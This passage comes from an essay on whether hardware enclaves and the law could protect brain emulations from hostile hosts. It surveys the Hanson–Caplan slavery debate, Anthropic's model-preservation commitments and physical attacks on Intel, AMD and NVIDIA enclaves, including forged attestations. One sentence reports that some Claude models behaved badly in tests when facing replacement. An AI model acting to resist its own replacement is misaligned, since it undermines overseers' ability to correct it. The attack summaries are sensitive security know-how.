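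*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) connects property with computer security. It concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. The paper is about catastrophic risk, not the welfare of emulations, but secure ownership of computing time matters to both. A thief who takes over a data centre ordinarily gains only computers, but one who also has a copy of a skilled emulation can use them to run a workforce or to imprison the emulation.

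Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on computer security. They think that open research and open-source software would make emulation safer if defenders can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They tentatively favour openness, because some arguments suggest that defenders can succeed.

For Ruth, this means that ownership is worth little if a burglar can use her machine without her noticing. A simple model of deterrence shows why. Suppose a host would gain $g$ by abusing her, the chance that a court finds out is $p$, and the penalty is $D$. A self-interested host obeys the law only if

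$$pD > g$$

If only one abuse in a thousand comes to light, the penalty has to be more than a thousand times the gain to deter it. However large the statutory fine, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a thief in another country may pay nothing. Once larger fines stop adding deterrence, the law can only deter more abuse by making it easier to detect or harder to commit, and both require some control over what happens inside computers.

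### Whether hosts would want slaves

Hanson and fellow economist Bryan Caplan disagreed about the gain $g$ in 2016. Hanson had argued in *The Age of Em* that employers would rarely use pain to motivate emulations, since employers in advanced industries rarely use it today. Caplan, in a review on Econlib that June, replied that today's workers would quit if employers did. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and produced a bomb quickly.

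Hanson answered that slaves have seldom been known for high productivity, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan objected in his next Econlib post that this research is about people who are free to leave. He added that past slave owners had to limit punishment because they did not know how much each slave could do. For example, an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 per cent of the workforce.

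Hanson then summarised some of the economic literature on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Owners who control everything a worker does, and threaten pain, do best with simple tasks such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. For complex work, owners have usually let slaves make many decisions and keep some income, or have turned slavery into a debt. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, for which he thinks debt would serve an owner about as well as slavery. He also put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly a third in the slave states. The blogger Hansen (2016) complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong.

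In July Caplan set out his own argument in five steps. Most humans would not see emulations as human, so their laws would not treat them as human. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Apart from morality and law, an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is not knowing what the worker can do, especially if the owner can choose docile people to copy. Copying solves this problem, because an owner can make a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and hold every later copy to the standard they set. Finally, human control would last, since treating emulations well would cost more as their numbers grew and docile workers would not rebel. He concluded that a large majority would effectively be slaves. This does not trouble him, because he thinks they would not be conscious.

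Hanson responded in *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans would be destructive, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be murder victims. This is reasonable for the first volunteers, but their expectations would not protect them if the law changed later. Hanson had already conceded in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill "a whole slave sector".

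Caplan's fourth step, his most original, depends on the host being able to copy workers without their consent. A host that could not open Ruth's sealed state could not run the test. A commenter on Caplan's post doubted that, even with the test, owners would know much about workers whose tasks kept changing. If a human checked once a day on a worker running a thousand times faster, the worker would live through about three years between checks. An owner could use fast emulations as overseers, but somebody would have to pay for them and watch them too.

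### Low wages and cheap victims

Hanson's other argument is that low wages leave little to steal. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, another Overcoming Bias post, he quotes Paul Krugman's argument that Russian serfdom developed mainly in the 16th century, when new land made labour scarce and free workers expensive. Enslaving someone is worthwhile only if their wage would be well above the cost of keeping them. Hanson therefore warns against minimum wages for emulations. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, people will be tempted to run hidden slaves, and finding them might require continual inspection of every object that could contain a computer. He would rather let wages fall close to the cost of hardware.

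How well this works depends on how close. Let $w$ be a free worker's wage, $c$ the cost of the hardware, $m$ the cost of guarding a slave, and $q$ the slave's output as a fraction of a free worker's. Slavery makes a profit only if

$$qw > c + m$$

If guarding costs nothing, how much work a slave must do to be profitable depends on how far wages exceed hardware costs. If wages are 1 per cent above hardware costs, a slave has to do more than 99 per cent as much work as a free person. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* argued that with so small a margin, the slightest legal obstacle, or a slight customer preference for free labour, would put slave owners out of business. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor takes Hanson to be hinting at wages 50 per cent above hardware costs, in which case a slave who did just over two-thirds as much work as a free person would be profitable. If wages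 are four times hardware costs, the top of Hanson's range, just over a quarter would be enough.

None of this deters a host who wants something other than labour. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson himself said that even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could confer great power. A reader of Caplan's post imagined a religion that obtains a copy of someone it considers a sinner and puts the copy in an endless simulated hell. Caplan wrote that Soviet and Nazi labour camps had produced so little because their main aim was "crushing hated enemies, not maximizing output".

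Cheap hardware makes hosts like these a worse problem. At Hanson's price of $10 each, a sadist could hold 1,000 victims for $10,000 a year. Hanson's argument that low costs make slavery unprofitable gives some reason to expect that ordinary companies would leave Ruth alone, but against the others she would need protection that did not depend on financial incentives.

### Promises by AI companies

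Until the law recognises digital persons, any that exist will depend partly on what their hosts choose to promise. The most developed promises so far come from the AI company Anthropic, though nobody has shown that its models have interests. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed, but it did not commit to acting on them.

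Anthropic gave several reasons, and called the models' possible welfare the most speculative. Another was safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a model. Anthropic responded to both requests.

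Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and after it asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In August 2026 its *Model deprecations* page still listed the commitment to preserve weights and a hope to make past models publicly available again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the original promises excellent first steps, beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs, but thought much remained to be done.

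Keeping the weights is cheap and avoids an irreversible loss. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an archived file that nobody was obliged to run. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, so it doesn't cover what a buyer or a bankruptcy court would do with the files. Anthropic made it in a public statement, not in a contract with anyone who represents the models. If the company changed its mind, a regulator might object that it had misled its customers, but nobody would clearly have the right to sue for the models' sake.

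A developer could bind itself by signing a contract with an independent trustee, giving the trustee an encrypted copy of the weights, and paying in advance for storage. The trustee could sue if the developer broke the contract, and would still hold the copy if the developer went bankrupt. Legislators could impose the same duty on every developer and on whoever bought its assets, and could let outsiders sue, as Chomanski proposes for animals. The contract or law would have to define terms such as "significant internal use", which a company can leave vague in a promise that only it interprets.

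### Evidence for a court

Supporters of enclaves answer the case for law by pointing out that a contract or statute helps Ruth only if she can prove that her host broke it. If she accuses an ordinary host of secretly running a copy of her, the main evidence is in the host's own logs, which the host can edit. The victim may be a copy that no longer exists, and Ruth may remember nothing.

Attestation would give the court records that the host did not write. Whenever Ruth's key service released her key, it could keep the signed statement that identified the chip and the home program. A judge could then see where she had permission to run, and a readable copy of her on any other machine would be strong evidence of theft. Her home program could also keep a sealed log of every input she received. If she complained of cruelty, she could open the relevant hours for the judge, who would know that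 a published program had written the log and that neither she nor the host could have altered it.

The signed daily message that would alert inspectors could also help a court if the hosting contract treated a missing message as a breach. The company would then have to explain the gap, so Ruth would not have to prove what had happened during it. This raises $p$ in the deterrence formula without requiring a larger penalty. An honest company could also answer a false accusation by showing that it had loaded only the approved program. But if the company could extract the chip's signing key, it could forge whatever record it needed, and the court would trust the forgery more than it would have trusted the company's logs.

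## Whether an enclave withstands the owner of the machine

In 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's attestation scheme still rated as fully trusted and up to date. A company with such a key could forge evidence for a court. It could also get hold of Ruth herself, because her key service relies on the same signatures.

Most computer security assumes an attacker who has to break in, but Ruth's host can open the machine's case whenever it likes.

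### What the chipmakers promise

Chipmakers promise much less against someone who can touch the hardware than against someone who controls only the software. Intel (2026) sets out the difference for SGX and TDX in a technical paper:

| What the memory protection should do | Attacker controls the software | Attacker has physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data secret | Yes | Partly |
| Detect altered data | Yes | No, or partly in a stronger optional mode |
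| Detect old data put back in place of new | Yes | No |

The "partly" in the first row comes from the way the processor encrypts memory, in blocks of 16 bytes. If $k$ is the encryption key, $a$ the block's address and $x$ its contents, the memory chip stores

$$c = E_k(a,\; x)$$

The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the contents, so the same contents at the same address produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Engineers call this deterministic encryption. Someone who sees the memory only once, for example by pulling a module out of a server that has just lost power, should learn very little. But someone who watches a block for hours can see when a value recurs and gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to contents. Intel acknowledges this and notes that programs can make it harder by varying sensitive data each time they write it, though this takes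 extra storage.

AMD's SEV-SNP, like TDX, protects a whole virtual machine. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and the company plans no remedy for them.

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential mode works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the design from experiments, patents and public documents. The mode should withstand a host that taps the link between the processor and the GPU, reinstalls the GPU's firmware or pulls the card out. It does not protect against someone who opens the chip's packaging to reach the memory inside. Ruth's mind would spend most of its time in that memory, unencrypted. But the memory is difficult to reach, and the attempt could easily destroy the chip, so the GPU may be the safest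 part of the machine.

But the GPU cannot protect her on its own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Gu and colleagues add that the processor's enclave holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, so a host that broke the enclave would not have to break into the GPU.

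### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that a host could exploit these exclusions without a specialised laboratory. BadRAM, published that year, made two addresses point to the same place in an AMD server's memory, so an attacker could reach protected data through an address that the processor did not protect. AMD and Intel responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on the attack. Intel's firmware, for example, checks for overlapping addresses before it enables SGX or TDX.

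The KU Leuven team got past such checks in 2025 with an attack called Battering RAM. For less than 50 euros, the team built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The board behaves normally while the server starts, then begins to redirect addresses "with just a flip of a switch," as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attack worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

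Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes how the attackers copied encrypted data from a victim's enclave into their own, which decrypted it for them. On AMD servers, they also recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine and put it back while a tampered machine was starting. The chip then signed a statement that the tampered machine was genuine, so the attackers got a real signature without stealing a signing key.

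WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer that read memory traffic without altering it. It built a dictionary of ciphertexts on Intel servers with DDR4 memory, which was enough to attack the keys SGX uses for attestation. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption had only ever offered limited secrecy against physical attackers, and that it did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended a stronger integrity mode, available on its newer server chips, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

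On 22 October 2025 Keysight wrote that the two attacks did not directly apply to TDX or to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Six days later Intel and AMD published notices about TEE.fail, which works on TDX and on DDR5 servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a host already does. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

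Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine Intel hardware. They could then sign an attestation for any program on any computer, with no enclave involved. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertext from the host's software, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext from someone who reads it off the wires.

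The researchers tried the attack on software that people were using, and it broke the TDX protection of every application that relied on dstack, a toolkit from Phala, the company whose software TEE_HEE used. An operator with this equipment could probably have read the passwords that TEE_HEE's makers had arranged never to see.

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the attack, lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected and does not change the company's position. Intel told the researchers that no update could alter the memory encryption in existing chips. The stronger integrity mode doesn't solve the problem either, since Intel gives it the same rating for secrecy, "partly".

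*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided it by including a value $v$ that changed with every write:

$$c = E_k(a,\; v,\; x)$$

With that design, identical memory contents looked different when encrypted. Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues explain that dropping it allowed protected memory to grow from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. An emulation would certainly need the larger size, so the change that could make enclaves large enough for Ruth also made them easier to read. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

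*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a newer attack that uses software alone to extract a secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Each chip derives its attestation signing keys from this seed. A firmware update normally gives the chip a new signing key, so that customers can stop trusting the old one. Someone who has the seed can calculate the new key as well, and can falsely claim to have installed the update. AMD might be able to stop further extractions, but it can't change a seed that somebody has already copied.

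### What leaks through timing and addresses

A host could learn something about Ruth even if it could not decrypt her memory. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses the processor accesses, and those often depend on the data. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) examined this in an SGX enclave, using an interposer that recorded addresses. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) reports that the attack recovered English words a user had looked up in a dictionary program inside the enclave. This did not require decrypting the entries, because each word led the program to a different place in memory.

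Timing can reveal similar information without any extra hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. A hostile program can measure how long its own requests take and work out which parts of the cache an enclave has been using. According to Intel's own paper, one of the company's defences against tampering can make this spying more precise, down to a single 64-byte line of memory.

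How much of this would apply to Ruth depends on her emulator. If it updates every connection in her brain in the same order at every step, the addresses will be the same whatever she is thinking. But most neurons are quiet at any moment, and a faster emulator would skip them. The addresses would then show which neurons had fired, and a host that also knew what Ruth was hearing could begin to match patterns with reactions. If one neuron in 100 fires in each step, an emulator that hides the pattern has to update about 100 times as many neurons as one that doesn't. People on Hanson's wages would be tempted to choose the faster emulator.

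Deterministic encryption adds to the problem because unchanged data keeps the same ciphertext. A host could see which parts of Ruth's memory changed after a conversation without knowing what they contained. The nearest known example of reading a mind this way is HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, listed on the blog Unmitigated Risk, that used ciphertext to extract the weights of an AI model.

Copying a whole person by these methods would still be difficult. A dictionary of ciphertexts works best when a block has only a few likely values, but the strengths of a brain's connections would vary enormously. Chuang and colleagues' equipment could also monitor only one memory channel at a time, on servers that need at least 16. A host would do better to steal the signing key and use it to trick Ruth's friends into sending her to its machine.

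### Why a forged attestation is worse than a leak

Suppose the company breaks into one of its own servers and extracts the key that proves the server is genuine. It tells Ruth's key service that her machine has failed and that a replacement is ready. It then sends an attestation with the correct fingerprint for her emulator and home program, but with its own public key in place of the enclave's. The service finds the signature valid and sends the key for Ruth's latest backup.

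The forgery lets the company read all of Ruth, including everything she knows, without attacking the machine she is running on or understanding any of its encrypted traffic. A leak from one enclave might have revealed only a conversation or a password. The company can now run her on an ordinary computer with no home program to refuse its messages, and it can copy and rewind her as it likes. The service's records would show that everyone had followed the correct procedure.

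The theft does not have to involve Ruth's host. If the service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, anyone who has her encrypted backup can use a key from any such processor in the world, so her safety depends on the worst-guarded one.

Requiring signatures from two manufacturers helps less than it seems. TEE.fail combined a forged Intel attestation with a genuine NVIDIA one from another computer. A home program that requires two signatures therefore also needs proof that both chips are in the same machine.

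A host might even be able to rewind Ruth without forging anything. Her defence is a counter on a separate chip, which her home program compares with its own count of inputs. But that count is in the enclave's memory along with her mind, and Intel does not promise to detect old data that a physical attacker puts back there. In principle, a host could restore yesterday's contents of the memory blocks that hold Ruth's mind and leave the count alone. The home program would accept the next input without detecting the change, and Ruth would not know that she had lost a day. Nobody has demonstrated this on anything as complicated as an emulation, but Battering RAM showed that an attacker can replay encrypted memory. Ruth's home program would therefore have to check regularly that her mind and the count still matched.

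### How long a mind has to stay secret

When passwords leak, customers can choose new ones, and the stolen list soon loses most of its value. Ruth would have no similar remedy if someone stole a copy of her. Even if she changed her passwords, the thief would still have her memories and skills, and a person to threaten. The copy would be as able to suffer in 50 years as it is today, and nobody could be sure of having deleted every duplicate.

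As with an obfuscated controller, a host can store Ruth's encrypted files until someone discovers a flaw. An enclave can erase a key it generated, but a chip can always recreate a sealing key derived from a permanent secret in its hardware. A host that kept both the chip and the files might therefore open them years later with an attack like the one on EPYC Milan. Ruth could reduce this risk by encrypting her saved states with a key held by her friends' service, which would delete it when she moves out.

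A simple formula shows what long exposure does. If the chance of a break that exposes a mind is $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance that the mind is still unexposed after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1 - p)^t$$

| Assumed chance of exposure each year | Unexposed after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
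| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A 1 per cent yearly risk of exposure would be quite good for a business that stores credit card numbers, but at that rate nearly two-thirds of minds would be exposed within a century. For a mind to have a 90 per cent chance of going a century without exposure, the yearly risk has to be about one in 1,000.

Nobody knows the real value of $p$. Unmitigated Risk lists new attacks on Intel or AMD enclaves in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but an attack in a research paper exposes Ruth only if someone uses it on a machine that holds her. An estimate of 1 per cent may be too high if the host is honest, but it is far too low if the host is hostile and can install an interposer on one of today's servers.

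The percentages also don't show how closely the risks are linked. If everyone runs on the same kind of chip, one flaw could expose them all, so at an annual risk of 1 per cent there might be a 61 per cent chance that everybody is safe after 50 years and a 39 per cent chance that nobody is. Using several kinds of chip would make it less likely that everyone is exposed at once, but would also give attackers more designs to study.

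The slower a digital person runs, the greater their risk of exposure per year of experience. Someone running at a thousand times human speed lives 1,000 years for each calendar year of risk. Hanson's retired emulation takes 1,000 calendar years to experience one year. If the risk of exposure is 1 per cent per calendar year, its chance of completing that one year of experience unexposed is about one in 23,000.

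### Keeping the owner away from the chip

The attacks on memory all require someone to tamper with the machine, so its makers could try to make tampering destroy what the attacker wants. Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-proof case that would enclose both a chip and its memory, leaving no exposed memory slot for an interposer. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the case would wipe the secrets inside, including the private key that signs attestations. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The tamper detector would work separately from everything else so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

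The design suits a company guarding a model better than it suits a person. A false alarm would stop Ruth and destroy whatever she had experienced since her last backup. She would need frequent backups somewhere else, encrypted with keys kept outside the case, and those would need protection too. Technicians also couldn't replace a faulty memory module without opening the case.

Petrie and colleagues' design was only a proposal when they published it in April 2025. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected that early versions might have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, also lists tamper resistance among the open problems, particularly against attackers with the resources of a state. Until someone builds such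 a case and skilled attackers fail to open it, Ruth would be relying on an untested design.

Guarding the room is more practical today. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed their attack, operators of blockchain services began to check where a chip was as well as what it was running. Some verify that it is in a known data centre, the kind of assurance *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses. A stricter method accepts only listed chips, so a key stolen from any other chip is useless. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for individual machines.

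In an ordinary cloud, however, the host itself guards the machine. Chuang and colleagues advise users of enclaves to use only a cloud provider they trust. That is sensible advice for a bank, but it doesn't help Ruth, because her host is the party she needs protection from.

The list becomes more useful if someone other than the host also controls the room. The host and an association of digital persons could each hold the key to one of two locks, keep their own cameras on the machines, and inspect every memory module before it went in. Installing an interposer would then require both parties to be dishonest, or one to be dishonest and the other very careless. None of this needs new technology, but it would be expensive, and guards would have to watch for decades for an attack that might take minutes. Blockchain services are already adopting location checks and lists of chips, but jointly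 guarding machines against a digital person's host is only an idea.

Ruth can also make the decision to admit a new machine harder to corrupt. She could use secret sharing to split her key among five key services, so that any three can rebuild it but the shares held by any two reveal nothing about it. If all five accepted the same Intel signature, a single forgery would get past all of them, so they should require different evidence. One might require Intel's signature, another NVIDIA's, and a third a report from someone who had inspected the machine that week.

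Secret, a blockchain network that promises to keep transactions private, gave every validating computer the same undivided master key, protected by an enclave. Chuang and colleagues broke one enclave and obtained the key to the whole network. Ruth should at least use a new key for each host, so that breaking one machine does not open the files she left on the others. But even a divided key has to be reassembled inside the enclave before she can run, and from then on her mind is readable inside that one machine. Keeping the key divided while she thinks would take multi-party computation, which is still far too slow.

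The easiest precaution is to leave as soon as somebody announces a flaw. Ruth's home program could subscribe to security notices and keep a second host ready. After BadRAM, she would only have needed to move elsewhere briefly while the host installed the fix. TEE.fail left her few alternative hosts, because it affected current server processors from both Intel and AMD, and NVIDIA's protection depends on one or the other. Her best choice would have been a machine run by someone she trusted more, such as her sister.

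Moving also depends on hearing about the flaw in time. Researchers usually tell the manufacturer before the public, and a hostile host that finds a flaw has no reason to tell anyone. Even if Ruth hears early, the old host may keep the encrypted files she leaves behind. It also controls the only cable out of the building, so it can stop her from leaving.

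## What a host can still do to a mind it cannot read

If chipmakers fixed every known flaw and nobody could forge an attestation, Ruth's host could not read or edit her, and the trusted counter would stop it from rewinding her. But the host would still supply her electricity, processor time and network connection.

Enclaves do not guarantee availability, so a host can still stop running a mind it cannot read. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, lists loss of availability among the risks its framework cannot remove. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, found that designs from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM all leave availability out of scope. The Intel, AMD and IBM designs do guarantee that a protected machine cannot disable the host's software. Cloud companies would be unlikely to buy chips that prevented them from switching off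 customers who had not paid.

### Switching off, pausing and slowing

Cryptography also cannot stop a host from cutting the power. *Secure homes for digital people* lists "killing me prematurely" among the things a host could still do to an obfuscated person. The home program cannot prevent this, but it can prepare by sending encrypted backups to another building while it is still running.

A pause would be painless, and Ruth might not notice it. *Triad* (2023), which proposes a trustworthy clock for enclaves, explains that a host can freeze an enclave for any length of time, and that the enclave cannot determine afterwards how much time has passed. After a year's pause, Ruth might accept a certificate that had expired months before.

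Newer chips make this harder to hide. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues report in *TriHaRd* (2025) that Intel TDX detects when a host has shifted a protected machine's clock and raises an error when the machine resumes, while AMD offers a clock that the host cannot alter. With either feature, Ruth's home program could probably measure how long a pause lasted and check whether she was getting the processor time she had paid for.

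It could also ask a time server outside the building. The home program notes the time $T_1$ when it sends the request, the server notes when the request arrives ($T_2$) and when it replies ($T_3$), and the home program notes when the reply arrives ($T_4$). It then estimates how far its own clock is behind:

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}$$

This estimate assumes that the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. If the host delays only the request by ten seconds, the estimate is wrong by five seconds, which is over an hour to someone running at a thousand times human speed. The server's signature doesn't help, because the times the server signed are correct. The home program can reject replies that take too long, unless the host has also slowed the clock the program uses to time them.

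Bettinger and colleagues therefore have enclaves on several machines compare their clocks. With $2f + 1$ machines, their protocol tolerates $f$ hostile hosts. Ruth would need some of those machines to be in other buildings, because her host controls every machine in its own building. The protocol also assumes an attacker who wants the clock service to keep running, and Ruth's host may be happy for it to stop. An accurate clock would let Ruth complain that she was running slowly, but would not get her more processor time.

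### Cutting the cable

If the host disconnects Ruth but keeps her running, she has a comfortable home but nobody to talk to. A critic commenting on Christiano's essay called this solitary confinement. The reply was that she could pause herself, or ignore the outside world and do other things at home. The critic answered that she would then have to choose between isolation and shutting down, and that the host could shut her down anyway.

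She might invite friends to live in her home before anything went wrong. They would have to trust her as much as she trusts her own host, or bring their own cryptographic protection. The slowdowns from the two layers of protection would multiply, so if each made a mind run ten times slower, a guest would run 100 times slower than an unprotected person. Another commenter suggested that she could create companions, perhaps from a modified copy of herself, but a companion with interests of its own would be imprisoned too.

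The home program can detect that signed messages have stopped arriving and pause Ruth automatically after a period she has chosen. This would be useful even with an honest host, because at a thousand times human speed, a day-long network fault would leave her alone for 2.7 subjective years. Waking her again depends on the host, which has to run the home program long enough to receive a message from a friend.

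### False messages and false friends

Signatures stop the host from forging letters from Ruth's friends, but it can still choose which genuine letters to deliver. It might let through an angry one and hold back the next day's apology. If her friends number their letters, she will notice a gap when a later letter arrives, but the host can prevent this by delivering nothing after the angry one.

Signatures also depend on keys that the host cannot guess. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, warn that a host can give a protected machine a false time and bad input for its random number generator. If Ruth made a key from numbers her host had chosen, the host could make the same key and sign letters in her name. Her home program should therefore get its random numbers from the processor.

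Ruth doesn't already know a stranger's key, so the host could invent a stranger. It could also impersonate a real friend with a stolen key. If thieves had copied the whole friend, the copy could answer questions about shared memories as well as the original, and might do so under duress. The reply to the critic accepted that such deception would happen wherever people were sometimes kidnapped. Ruth could ask several friends in different places to confirm important news, but this helps only if the host lets their answers through.

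### Persuasion and imitation

The host can also try to talk Ruth into giving herself up. Christiano considered denying himself the ability to inspect his own code, or restricting himself in other ways, but thought he could still end up in trouble "given enough persuasion". Ruth's home program could require three friends to approve any release of her key, then wait a week before releasing it. But if the host had cut her off from those friends, the same rule would stop her from moving to a safer machine. The rule also would not protect the passwords and other secrets she remembers, since she can reveal those in conversation.

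The counter gives the host only one attempt at each conversation, and Ruth remembers every attempt. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that the host could get around this by training an AI model to imitate her, using its messages to Ruth and her replies, and then rehearsing on the imitation. The commenter expected future models to have so much practice at imitating humans that the host might need surprisingly little material from her.

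Even a mediocre imitation could help a lot. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 would work on Ruth. The imitation falls for 90 per cent of the approaches that would work on her, and for 1 per cent of those that would not. An approach that has succeeded on the imitation then works on Ruth with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%$$

The host can rehearse until it has ten such approaches. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works on her is about 58 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for ten approaches chosen at random.

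An imitation cannot reveal a password that Ruth never disclosed, and it cannot sign letters as her. Encryption hides her conversations with friends, so the host learns only from what she says to it and what other people pass on. The commenter suggested that she use software to rephrase her words and remove traces of her personality, and that she talk only to people who keep little of what she says, but admitted that both precautions would make lasting friendships difficult. They would also come too late if Ruth had published a lot before her brain was scanned. If the imitation became accurate enough to have interests of its own, the host could harm it too, and no enclave would protect it.

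### Whether a coercive host would run her at all

The critic's main objection was that a host could still delete Ruth. Protection against rewinding prevents her backups from accepting new input, so deleting the running copy could be final however many backups her friends hold. The critic also argued that a host that could not coerce her would have no reason to run her or keep her file. The scheme would then help only against hosts willing to enslave her but unwilling to kill her painlessly, and the critic doubted there would be many.

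The reply accepted most of this and called it the purpose of the scheme, because a host with nothing to gain from Ruth will not try to run her, and not being run is better for her than extreme coercion. The critic conceded that this would discourage businesses from offering cheap hosting and secretly putting their residents to work, but still worried about deletion.

The reply is stronger before Ruth moves in than afterwards. A host that expects to gain nothing may never ask for her file, but one that already has it loses nothing by deleting it. The reply also relies on the assumption, shared by enclave designers, that the host weighs what it would gain and lose. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes the technology's aim as making attacks no longer "economically or logically viable", and notes that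 some attackers, such as states, may judge this differently.

The reply works fairly well against a host that wants labour. The host cannot hurt Ruth until she obeys, or set her targets by testing copies, as Caplan expected owners to do. It can threaten to switch her off, and the threat may succeed if she would rather work than die. Her home program could weaken the threat by pausing her whenever the host demanded unpaid work. The program's code is public, so the host could see in advance that threats would earn it nothing. But the program would have to recognise such a demand, and a host could exploit her less openly by raising her rent while making it difficult to leave. A host that controlled the cable could take nearly everything she earned.

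A host that wants a ransom does not need to run Ruth. It can keep her encrypted file on a disk and offer to return it to her friends, as criminals already do with companies' data. Her friends should be willing to pay no more than the value of what they cannot recover without the file. That is one month of her memories if they can start a backup from last month, or her whole life if protection against rewinding stops her backups from running. This protection therefore makes her a more valuable hostage, so the reply fails here.

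A cruel host cannot send Ruth pain that her home program has to accept, so the worst it can do to her while she is running is isolate her. She might refuse to pause because she hoped for rescue, and spend years alone, though an automatic pause would prevent this. The host could still kill her, and her friends would grieve. A host that mainly wanted someone to hurt would probably look for a person without an enclave.

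### An outside body that checks on residents

The critic proposed a trusted agency that would regularly check that every resident was running, and punish hosts that could not prove it. The signed daily message that might alert an inspector is a simple version. To measure speed as well, the agency could send Ruth's home program a fresh random number. The home program would sign it together with $s$, the number of steps her emulator had completed. If the agency receives these reports at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ on its own clock, her average speed between them was

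$$r = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

The host cannot prepare the reports in advance because it does not know the random numbers. Tampering with Ruth's clock does not change the result. If Ruth wanted to pause herself, the home program would send a signed notice first.

MITRE uses a similar signal, which it calls a dead man's switch. If a protected machine stays silent for too long, the system that checks it stops trusting it. This is sensible for a company, which can cancel the machine's passwords and start another machine, but Ruth's accounts should stay open while somebody finds out what has happened to her. The checks would also have to be frequent enough for her speed. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, checks once a minute would leave nearly 17 hours of her time between them.

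If a resident goes silent, nobody can tell from the silence alone whether the host caused it, since a storm can cut a cable too. The critic also wanted hosts to prove that they held an up-to-date copy of each resident. It would be safer to make them deliver that copy, encrypted, to the agency. If Ruth were then deleted, she would lose only what she had experienced since the last delivery, provided that somebody had the legal right and the technical means to start the copy.

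### A public ledger as clock and newspaper

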